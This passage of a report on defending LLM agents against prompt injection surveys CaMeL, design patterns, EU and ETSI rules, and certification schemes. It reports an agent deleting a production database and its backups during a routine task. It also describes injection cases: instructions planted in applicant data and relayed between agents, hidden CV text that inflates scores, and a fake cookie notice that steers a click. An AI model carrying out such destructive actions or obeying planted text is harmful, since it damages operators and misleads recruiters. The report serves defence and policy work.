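Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model has to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If Bob's email says that the document has moved to another folder, an ordinary assistant can look there, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan allowed for it. In several maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period, and the plan continued as if this were the data requested. The planning model also needs a description of each tool's output in advance, so somebody must document every tool.

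The loss is greater for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, because their plans have to allow for pop-ups, failed clicks and unexpected pages. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, built a protected agent of this kind. Its plans contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in AgentDojo. They report that it retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models, on a measure that counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. With one attempt, it solved only 28% of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. The agent did better with better planning models, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

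Neither study used policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues left them out because any selection would have been arbitrary. Their figures therefore don't account for the tasks that policies would block or the time people would spend approving exceptions. CaMeL's designers, quoted by Willison, admit that users have to write and maintain the policies. They also warn of user fatigue, in which people asked for approval too often start to approve everything. A ministry with 50 tools would have to decide which sources may influence each one, and revise those decisions when the tools change. Its policies would have to be strict enough to stop harmful calls without sending staff constant approval requests.

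CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "close every incident ticket or pass it on before finishing". Nikolaou and colleagues therefore add a program that checks all possible paths through a plan before the interpreter runs it. If any path would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, the program rejects the plan and returns the faulty path to the planning model for repair. Because the program simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans. A language model can help turn written rules into the program's formal notation, but somebody still has to check that the translation is right.

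Google has published the code for CaMeL, and Microsoft has published the code for a similar system called Fides, so deployers can try both on their own tasks. This is worth doing because benchmark results don't show how often an office's normal work would need a step that wasn't in the original plan.

### When one agent instructs another

A group of agents may not be safe even if every agent uses CaMeL. In a database of job applicants, Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. They then asked a group of three agents to send a coworker a summary of the details by chat message. The agent that searched the database and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model read the planted instruction as part of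 a trusted request and added the email to its plan.

All the attacks in the table above that still succeeded against CaMeL worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent them by sending the instruction and the data separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction. No attack then succeeded in their tests, but the share of maintenance tasks solved fell by another 3.2 points on average. A deployer who combines protected agents from different suppliers therefore needs to check each agent and also what the agents pass to each other.

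### Simpler designs

Many applications don't need an assistant that can write its own programs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger harmful actions.

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
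|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | Change what a planned email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and passes on only a restricted result, such as yes or no | Change the result for its own document |
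| Two models | The planning model handles values by name without seeing them | Change those values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's text before the model writes its answer | Influence earlier steps, such as a database search |

The more restricted a design is, the easier it is to see that it is safe, but the fewer tasks it can do. An action selector works well for a customer service assistant that can only show an order or open the password page, but not for an assistant that has to answer questions about a project from a hundred emails.

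David C's rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it processes. He credits the idea to an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, Copilot would have lost access to the company's confidential files as soon as the EchoLeak email entered the prompt. A deployer can apply the rule without knowing how often the model resists attacks.

Under a strict interpretation of the rule, a model keeps only the privileges shared by everyone whose text is in its prompt. That would make many assistants nearly useless after reading a whole inbox, since most inboxes contain messages from strangers. CaMeL is less drastic because only the reading model loses its privileges. The planning model has read only the manager's request, so it can keep the manager's privileges.

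### Why judgements remain exposed

All these designs protect actions better than judgements. Suppose the recruiter uses CaMeL, and the plan is for the reading model to score each CV and the assistant to show the ten highest scores. One applicant's hidden text raises their score from 5 to 9. The assistant makes no extra tool call, and the score goes only to the recruiter, who is allowed to see it. Every guarantee holds, but an unsuitable candidate gets an interview. Planted text can bias a manuscript review, a summary of public submissions or a diagnosis in the same way, because the output is the judgement.

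A stricter policy wouldn't solve this. A deployer can forbid untrusted text from influencing an email's address, because the address can come from the staff directory. But a CV has to influence its own score. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a stricter standard from *The LLMbda Calculus*, under which changing the untrusted input must not change what the system does or produces. A scoring system that met this standard would give every CV the same score. CaMeL's labels record that the CV influenced the score, but not whether the influence came from the applicant's experience or from a hidden instruction.

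A manipulated judgement can also lead to a harmful action if the plan depends on it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The agent's plan included closing cookie notices, so the reading model located the fake one. The agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site. Control-flow integrity couldn't prevent the click because it was part of the plan. Policies are hard to write for such agents because a click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on its position.

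Some judgements are easier to protect because the facts behind them are available elsewhere. In the cooling-water pump example, the operator could set a policy requiring measured values in a work order to come from the sensor's own records. The contractor's false 4 would then never reach the work order. A journal can't do the same for a manuscript, because no trusted database records whether a new argument is sound.

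### Partial remedies for judgements

One remedy is to have a separate model read each document, as in the map-reduce design. An applicant can then raise their own score but can't get the model to mark down a rival. For product reviews, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest reducing each review to fixed categories, such as "good price", before combining the results. If 20 reviews rate a toaster from one to five stars, one manipulated rating can change the average by at most 0.2 stars. In Consult, this approach would stop one person's instruction from removing a theme found in other people's responses. But the tool would need a list of themes beforehand, and it is partly meant to produce that list.

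Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that applicants can also raise their scores by sending a particularly good-looking CV. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an invented degree is a visible claim that the recruiter can check and hold against the applicant, whereas every visible statement in a CV with a hidden instruction may be true.

Restricting the reading model's answers to fixed formats also helps. The recruiter could ask for years of experience and the highest degree instead of an overall impression. Planted text could still change five years to 15, but the recruiter can check a number against the CV in seconds. For a chatbot that passes patients' symptoms to a doctor, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a fixed list of symptoms with no free text. This keeps instructions out of the summary, but the model may still record a symptom that the patient doesn't have.

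A deployer can also require the model to cite a passage for every claim, which makes invented claims easier to detect, but not omissions. For example, if a system answers questions about medicines by showing extracts from the official leaflet, every sentence the patient sees is genuine, but a manipulated model could still leave out the warning against taking the medicine during pregnancy.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for these remedies from how the designs work, but don't measure how much they reduce bias. Foerster and colleagues tested cross-checks on the reading model's judgements about what was on the screen, by comparing the screenshot with the page's code and, separately, by asking other models to confirm the result. The code check stopped the fake cookie notice in one type of advertisement but not in another. The other models couldn't reliably tell fake notices from real ones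 without also raising many false alarms. An image with subtly altered pixels got past even the strictest version of the check. These tests involved screens, so they are only indirect evidence about documents, but a second model that reads the same manipulated CV has a similar weakness.

The experiments on documents are not much more encouraging. Tomazini and colleagues' warning to disregard recommendations inside a manuscript had little effect overall, and the combined defences in the Spanish aid experiment did little to prevent falsified summaries. Xia's check on solar systems worked far better because it used meters that the original attacker didn't control. A recruiter can similarly confirm an applicant's most important claims with former employers. For a manuscript or a consultation, the closest equivalent is to have a person read the manuscript, or a random sample of the consultation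 responses, before seeing the model's verdict.

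## What EU law and the ETSI standard require of input handling

The safeguards described so far are mostly optional. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will oblige the makers of some AI systems to protect them against manipulated input. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a voluntary security standard in December 2025 that covers many more systems. Both texts are broad enough to cover a hidden line in a CV, but neither limits how often such a line may manipulate the system.

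### Article 15 of the AI Act

The Act places its heaviest technical duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. This duty applies to the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service. A deployer that builds its own system is also a provider.

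High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, including those caused by contact with people or other systems. This would cover the applicant who forgets to delete a form's note to assessors. The systems must also withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

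Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a CV fits that description well. The contractor's false correction to the pump reading is harder to classify. It is designed to cause a mistake, but a provider could argue that the assistant accurately copied a sentence from the report and that the contractor exploited no vulnerability. If that argument succeeded, only the general duty on errors would apply.

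Deployers may learn little about a system's resistance to manipulation from its instructions for use. Providers must declare the system's accuracy there, but Article 15 doesn't require them to declare how often attacks succeeded. Guo and colleagues' results showed that accuracy is a poor substitute for that figure.

### Which uses are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check under EU product law. Some medical software would qualify this way. A system can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, public services and critical infrastructure.

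The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply Annex III of the AI Act. Their opening chapter (*Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI*, 2026) says that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The table combines some of the Commission's examples with uses from earlier sections, so some of its classifications are inferences.

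| Use | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring CVs | High-risk | Annex III lists recruitment, and a score evaluates the applicant |
| Reviewing manuscripts or labelling texts for a study | Not high-risk | Not in Annex III |
| Sorting responses to a public consultation | Not high-risk | Not in Annex III |
| Judging whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits | High-risk | In Annex III |
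| Filing visa documents in fixed folders | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Translating between a transport control centre and drivers | High-risk | Contributes to safe operation |
| Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | Not high-risk | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Answering questions about a network maintenance manual | Not high-risk | No direct safety function |

Much of the research and consultation work described in earlier sections is therefore outside Article 15. Annex III covers university admissions and the marking of students' work, but not the review of a researcher's manuscript. Its entries on democratic processes cover systems meant to influence elections or referendums. An EU ministry using a tool like Consult would have no duties under Article 15, even if the tool left out an objection that should have changed the minister's decision.

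The classification depends on what the provider intends the system for, so a general office assistant such as Copilot would normally fall outside the high-risk category too. An employer that turns one into a CV scorer can become the provider of a high-risk system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, then requires the original supplier to give the employer technical documentation, details of known limitations and access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have to test the system's handling of hidden text without that help.

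### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with a listed purpose is exempt if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. Providers decide for themselves whether this applies, but must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, for example by evaluating their performance at work. Adding a human reviewer doesn't make a system exempt either.

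The European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. A program may file visa documents under "identity documents" or "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates, but it loses the exemption if it hides documents, labels some as less useful or suggests whether the applicant is credible. A tool counts as preparing for an assessment if it gives an official the relevant legal provisions, but not if it recommends a decision.

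These distinctions work less well when somebody has tampered with the documents. One of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task is turning unstructured data into structured data. In one such task, Watson and colleagues planted text that nearly always falsified a value. A tool that copies an applicant's income from a letter into a form makes no judgement, but the official deciding on the benefit will rely on its figure.

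The draft could still bring such a tool under Article 15, because the exemption doesn't cover output that materially influences a decision. But a provider that considers only honest letters may well conclude that copying a figure doesn't materially influence the decision.

### Power, water and other infrastructure

For infrastructure, Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's draft limits this to operators that an EU country has identified as critical under a separate directive. Article 15 would not cover a small waterworks without that status, even if its assistant had the same weaknesses as a large operator's.

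The Omnibus defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. Systems used solely for efficiency, convenience or other purposes unrelated to safety don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The assistant that postpones replacing a pump's bearing is a borderline case. The draft includes systems that detect the need for maintenance if skipping it could directly lead to physical harm, but it excludes the gas pipeline system in the table. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. The assistant is probably not high-risk if the pump has an automatic cut-out, but it might be if the pump doesn't have one.

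The same software could therefore be high-risk at one plant but not at another, although its provider has to classify it before selling it. Providers may not know which customers are critical operators, since that status can be confidential. The Commission suggests that critical operators require compliance in their contracts, which they can do without revealing their status.

### When the duties begin

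The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them when it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components.

Many older systems will have longer to comply. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A company could therefore launch a CV scorer in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without complying with Article 15.

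Article 111, which contains this rule, doesn't specify whether replacing the language model inside a system counts as a significant change. It should count, because a new model can respond quite differently to the same hidden text. But a provider might argue that only a component has changed and that the design is the same.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Providers shouldn't have to work out what "appropriate" means entirely by themselves. The Commission asks European standards organisations to write technical standards that support the Act. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to such a harmonised standard, authorities presume that systems that follow it meet the requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. A cybersecurity standard could, for instance, specify which attacks the provider of a CV scorer should test.

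These standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council cite the delay as a reason for postponing the duties. They ask the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time" but don't name a date. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also describes the harmonised standards as pending in its *Conformity assessment guideline*, written before the Omnibus was approved. Without a harmonised standard on cybersecurity or robustness, each provider has to choose its own tests and justify that choice.

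A high-risk AI system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. This applies only as far as the system's declaration of conformity covers Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The provider still has to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

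### What EN 304 223 requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) applies to AI systems whether or not the AI Act classes them as high-risk. It would cover a journal's review tool or a ministry's consultation tool, but ETSI didn't design it for systems that academics build only for research and won't deploy. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. EN 304 223 cites the AI Act only as background, so complying with the standard doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

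In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The main provisions on input handling are these:

| Provision | Content | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure | shall |
| 5.1.2-6 | Systems get only the permissions they need on other systems | shall |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developers tell deployers about threats they can't resolve, and deployers tell users | shall |
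| 5.2.1-4.1 | Developers and deployers check and sanitise data and inputs | shall |
| 5.2.3-3 | Developers and deployers re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | shall |
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers ensure security testing before release | shall |
| 5.2.5-2 | Deployers test before deployment | shall |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Independent specialists do the security testing | should |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers test again after major updates | should |
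| 5.4.2-1 | Deployers log system and user actions | shall |
| 5.4.2-2 | Deployers analyse the logs | should |

A deployer that followed all of this would be much better prepared than one that just bought an assistant and switched it on. It would have to repeat evaluations and run its own tests, so it couldn't rely only on the figures in a developer's system card. But it could still use staff who had helped to build the system as testers, because independence is only a recommendation.

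### What the provisions leave out

The introduction to EN 304 223 lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but none of the provisions mentions it. The provision on analysing threats gives data poisoning and two attacks that reveal training data as examples. Another recommends checking that a model's outputs don't give deployers or users "unintended influence over the system", but it omits third parties such as the applicant who wrote the CV.

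Provision 5.1.2-2 still covers the applicant. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes, and the hidden line fits that definition. The broad wording also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. However, a deployer with little experience of language models could work through every provision without realising that it needs to test for hidden instructions. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* mentions a planned ETSI document on the risks of generative AI, TR 104 159, which may fill this gap.

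EN 304 223's rule on permissions would have done little against EchoLeak. Copilot needs access to an employee's email and files to answer questions about them, so that access is "required for functionality". The standard doesn't require permissions to drop when a stranger's text enters the prompt, as David C's rule does.

Sanitisation means cleaning and validating inputs to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. A program that removes white text from CVs would qualify, but no program can recognise a false income figure from the letter alone. The wording also ties the duty to "designing the model" and to later revisions, so it isn't clear that a deployer must check every CV that arrives.

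The provision on unresolved threats is unusually frank for a security standard. Because prompt injection may never be fully preventable, the provision implies that nearly every developer of these systems must warn deployers, who must then warn users. The recruiter would get a warning but the applicants wouldn't, because ETSI defines users as only the employees and consumers who use the system. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, detailed advice on the danger and what to do about it.

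The logging requirement covers "system and user actions", which needn't include the full text the model received. A log showing only that Copilot answered a question at 10:14 wouldn't help anyone searching months later for an email like the one used in EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral's advice to record prompts and retrieved sources therefore goes further than the standard.

### How an assessor would test "withstand"

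ETSI can't have meant provision 5.1.2-2 literally, because it acknowledges in another provision that "a higher level of risk will remain" after developers and deployers have applied controls. Probably no current language model meets the literal requirement, since participants in Gray Swan's competition beat every model they attacked. But if systems may sometimes fail, an assessor needs to know how often is acceptable, and the standard doesn't set a limit.

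A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess conformity with EN 304 223. According to Wired-Gov, it was still in development in January 2026. It is unclear how, or how strictly, it will require compliance with 5.1.2-2 to be tested.

The result could depend on which test is used. Suppose one assessor tries 300 published attacks on a CV scorer and none succeeds. Another gives two specialists a week to adapt their attacks to the same scorer, and 60 of 300 attempts succeed. Both could report their results truthfully and reach opposite conclusions about whether the scorer withstands attacks. CAISI found a similar gap between existing and newly developed attacks on one agent.

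TS 104 216 would therefore need to specify what the attackers know, how long they have, whether they may adapt their attacks and what counts as success. Even without a pass mark, that would make results from different assessors easier to compare.

### Continuous auditing and model updates

Test results apply to a particular combination of model, instructions, text-extraction program and filters. When a supplier updates the model with further training, its answers can change, so a hidden line that used to fail may work.

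ETSI (2026) gives the same reason for its specification TS 104 008, arguing that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*, as ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) is titled in full, sets out a process that an organisation can use for self-assessment, an outside assessment or certification:

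1. The organisation identifies the laws and standards the system has to meet.
2. It identifies the risks and turns the requirements into measurements.
3. Software collects evidence during development and operation.
4. The system's conformity status changes when new results require it.

For the CV scorer, a deployer might choose 200 test CVs with hidden instructions and require that no more than two scores rise by over a point. Software would run the test every night and after every update. If nine scores rose by that much after an update, the system would lose its conforming status, and the recruiter could return to the old version or read the CVs personally. An annual audit might not find the problem for months.

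The recruiter can return to the old version only if the supplier still offers it. EN 304 223 recommends, but does not require, that developers give deployers numbered versions and preview access, which would also let the recruiter run the 200 CVs through the new version before switching.

*Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes TS 104 008, which the institute helped to write, as the first specification for tracking compliance with AI rules continuously and automatically. Automation suits some risks better than others. One of ETSI's worked examples is a support assistant that might leak personal data. Software can often recognise a leaked account number, but it can't easily detect that a summary has left out an argument. A nightly run of the same 200 CVs can also miss new attacks, as any fixed test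 can.

### Whether the rules should contain numbers

TS 104 008 calls for measurable requirements, so somebody has to decide how many raised scores are acceptable, for example two but not nine. Neither Article 15 nor EN 304 223 helps set that limit.

Lawmakers have good reasons for avoiding a general limit. Article 15 applies to water-pressure sensors as well as CV scorers, and a failure rate that is tolerable for one may be dangerous for the other. Attacks and defences also change faster than laws. If lawmakers had based a limit on one of the tests that developers have since dropped as too easy, nearly every system would now pass.

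A limit on successful attacks also means little unless it defines success. Gray Swan's competition counted mainly the harmful actions that were concealed. Claude Opus 4.5's published rate there would have met a 1% cap, but the model would have failed if every harmful action had counted.

Without a numerical threshold, though, an assessor has little basis for rejecting a poor result. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists the checks that depend on context, including whether robustness testing is thorough and whether protections are "strong and appropriate". If a provider finds that 4% of attacks succeed and calls this appropriate, an assessor who disagrees can't point to a rule the system has broken.

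An assessor can fail a company that ran no tests, kept no logs or gave its assistant needless permissions, because each of these clearly violates EN 304 223. The assessor can enforce the steps a company must take, but has much less power over how well the system performs. This is a serious weakness for input handling, because a company can complete every step and still have a CV scorer that obeys hidden text.

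Providers will often be the first to interpret the vague wording. Outside assessors currently check only the biometric systems among the uses in Annex III, so the maker of a CV scorer will assess its own product. Authorities can disagree later, and Fraunhofer FOKUS puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But there is no official limit on failure rates, so an authority that wants to fine a company because a 4% rate is too high has to defend its own figure in court.

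The Act sets no minimum for accuracy, but it requires providers to declare a figure, which customers can check. A similar compromise could apply to attacks. If providers had to declare how often attacks succeeded and under what conditions, an assessor could repeat the tests and reject a system that did worse than claimed. Providers could still declare figures that are easy to meet, but customers and competitors would see them.

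Article 15 already tasks the Commission with encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods, so the Commission could start with a common method for testing systems against attacks. Fixed limits could follow for narrow uses where people agree on what counts as a failure, such as copying a measured value into a work order. Limits would be much harder to set for summarising 50,000 consultation responses, because two careful officials may disagree about what the summary should contain.

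## What certificates and audits examine

A deployer that can't test a system itself may ask the supplier for a certificate or an audit report. Under most current schemes, the recruiter would learn very little from a pass about how the CV scorer handles a hidden line or an applicant's stray note, because the schemes examine the company, its paperwork or its safeguards more closely than the system's behaviour.

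The table compares four kinds of scheme. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a checklist for applications, published by OWASP, a non-profit known for its software security guidance. AIUC-1, from a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a certificate for individual AI agents. US government bodies are working on guidance and standards but don't issue certificates.

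| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AISVS 1.0 | AIUC-1 | US government work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The organisation | Mainly the application's design and safeguards | The vendor's controls and one agent's behaviour | Security controls, agents' identity and permissions |
| Who tests | An outside certification body | The developer, the customer or a hired tester | AIUC tests behaviour, an auditor checks controls | No official assessor |
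| Adaptive attacks | Not required | Depends on the tester | Regular attacks, not necessarily adapted to the agent | Only in separate research |
| Pass mark | Meeting the management requirements | Meeting each requirement at the chosen level | Pass rates for different risks | None |
| How long it lasts | Usually three years, with yearly checks | No expiry date | One year, with tests at least every three months | Not applicable |
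| Public report | Usually only the certificate | Up to the organisation | A short register entry | Not applicable |

### Certifying the organisation

The "management system" in ISO/IEC 42001 consists of policies, responsibilities and procedures, not software. A company has to assess the risks of its AI, decide what to do about them and check whether its measures work. Suppose the maker of the CV scorer lists hidden text as a risk, has an engineer compare extracted text with visible text, and reviews the results every quarter. A certification body can confirm this without testing the scorer on a CV that contains hidden text. A competitor that rated hidden text as a minor risk and never tested for it might get the same certificate.

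A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, makes the audits more rigorous. Published in July 2025, it adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, according to ISO (2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need their own competence criteria because this is a new certification market. An auditor who understands language models is more likely to ask the competitor why it never tested for hidden text. But the audit still examines the company's management. ISO says product certification schemes can also use the new standard, and such schemes could include tests of the system.

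IEC (2025) classes ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a third-party assessment, so the certifier must be independent of the supplier it assesses, and accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers. The recruiter can therefore be fairly confident that a certified supplier has the procedures it claims to have.

### A checklist for the application

The current stable version of OWASP's standard, AISVS 1.0, contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Separate chapters cover input validation and adversarial robustness, and others cover agents, output control and monitoring. OWASP offers AISVS as a source of testable technical controls to use alongside standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, and states that AISVS is not a governance framework.

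Every requirement has one of three levels. The first applies to all AI applications. The second is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, which would include the CV scorer. The third is for systems in critical infrastructure, such as a power company's maintenance assistant, and others that need protection from sophisticated attacks.

OWASP wants every requirement to be verifiable, and gives the example "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." That requirement is either met or not, whereas resistance to a hidden instruction is a matter of degree. A tester can confirm that a filter screens every CV, but the filter may still miss most attacks adapted to it, as Nasr and colleagues found with the defences they tested.

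LRQA, which sells assurance services, says that organisations often have AI policies and risk assessments but no repeatable proof that their controls withstand realistic attacks. It expects AISVS to help, but that depends on how the tester works. One tester might report "Level 2" after a week of attacks, and another after an afternoon of reading configuration files. OWASP publishes suggested audit steps and evidence for each requirement, which should narrow the difference. A buyer would still need to see the attack results and know which version of the standard was used, since the next release may renumber or change the requirements.

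### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1 is the only one of these schemes that requires somebody to attack the system repeatedly. AIUC launched it in 2025 as part of an insurance business. According to Fortune (2025), the investor Nat Friedman had been looking for an AI insurance start-up for a couple of years. He ran GitHub when it launched its coding assistant and saw how wary customers were of adopting it.

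According to *axigetik*, an AWS Marketplace listing for a firm that helps companies prepare for certification, the standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Because half the controls are optional, two certified companies may have rather different safeguards. LatticeFlow AI summarises the two controls that matter most for hostile input: qualified third parties must test the system against adversarial input, including prompt injection, and the company must have monitoring that detects such input and responds in real time.

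Schellman (2026), the first firm that AIUC authorised as an auditor, describes how the work is divided, and Cloud Security Alliance published Schellman's account of the process. For a company that sells customer service agents, it goes roughly like this:

1. The company decides which agent to have assessed. Schellman suggests starting with the riskiest.
2. AIUC's staff go through the company's policies, documentation, safeguards and test procedures, and identify gaps.
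3. AIUC's staff help the company close the gaps.
4. AIUC attacks the agent with adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. The full programme includes thousands of them.
5. The auditor collects evidence about the company's controls and writes a report.
6. AIUC issues the certificate.

This usually takes four to eight weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a company that holds the certificate, says the certificate is valid for 12 months and that technical testing continues at least every three months.

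Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent. Vendors can therefore choose what to submit for certification, including the tools and data flows. A vendor could certify an agent that only answers questions about deliveries, then sell a version that also issues refunds. Planted text that made the certified agent give a wrong delivery date might make the sold version issue a refund.

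A pass is also hard to interpret. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and Schellman's Danny Manimbo, argues for the scheme on the grounds that an agent either passes thousands of adversarial tests or doesn't. But Fini, which sells customer service agents, describes the results as pass rates over a fixed set of tests, with no single overall score. If so, an agent that fails 20 of 4,000 tests could be certified or rejected, depending on the threshold and on which 20 it failed.

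The large number of tests can also create too much confidence. If an agent passes all 3,000 tests but only 300 involve instructions planted in documents, the 3/n rule supports a failure rate below 1% for planted instructions, not below 0.1%, and only for instructions like those tested. Adding new scenarios every quarter helps keep the tests current, as CAISI recommends, but the testers would also have to revise their attacks after seeing how this agent responds.

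Quarterly tests are better than a yearly audit, but models change quickly. If a vendor switches to a new model the day after a test, its customers could have no evidence about that model for almost three months.

Customers see little of this unless they ask. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*, the public entry for a certified maker of customer service agents, explains in general terms that AIUC-1 covers a specific system and involves quarterly attacks. The audit report is about 100 pages long, according to the podcast. Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions and tools the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He warns that a company can satisfy some controls on safety and societal effects with documents alone.

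AIUC-1 is less suited to the recruiter than to a company with a customer service agent. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some of the outputs that outside testers look for, such as offensive content, high-risk advice, bias, deception and answers outside the agent's task. A CV score that a hidden line has raised from 5 to 9 looks like an ordinary answer within the task. The recruiter would have to ask whether AIUC had given the system the same CV with and without planted text to see if the score changed.

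### US government work on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed control overlays for AI in August 2025. An overlay adapts controls from NIST's general security catalogue to a particular use, such as an office assistant or an agent. In February 2026, CAISI, part of NIST, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage common standards for agents. Neither the overlays nor the initiative provides a certificate that a buyer can ask for.

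NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in the same month on how organisations should identify agents and authorise what they do. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident that shows why this matters. In May, an agent at the software company PocketOS came across mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

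Nobody had planted an instruction in that case, but tighter permissions would limit the damage from a planted one in the same way. They would not prevent errors in a CV score or a summary of public submissions, which an agent can get wrong whatever its permissions. David Soto, the security chief at Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts are "barely starting". He wants the government to adapt existing rules to agents, which might give buyers something usable sooner than new standards would.

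### Audits under Illinois law

Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, is the first US state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

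The law addresses catastrophic risks, which must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. An agent tricked by a planted email into attacking a power grid could meet this definition, but a manipulated CV score, manuscript review or consultation summary is far outside it.

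Even then, the auditor would mainly check whether the developer has followed the law and its own published framework for managing such risks. If the developer promised in the framework to test resistance to planted instructions, the auditor can check that it ran those tests, but otherwise the auditor may have no reason to look. The audit also covers the developer, not the power company that connected the model to its email and maintenance records.

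The auditor must explain in the report each way the developer fell short, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### California's rules for auditors

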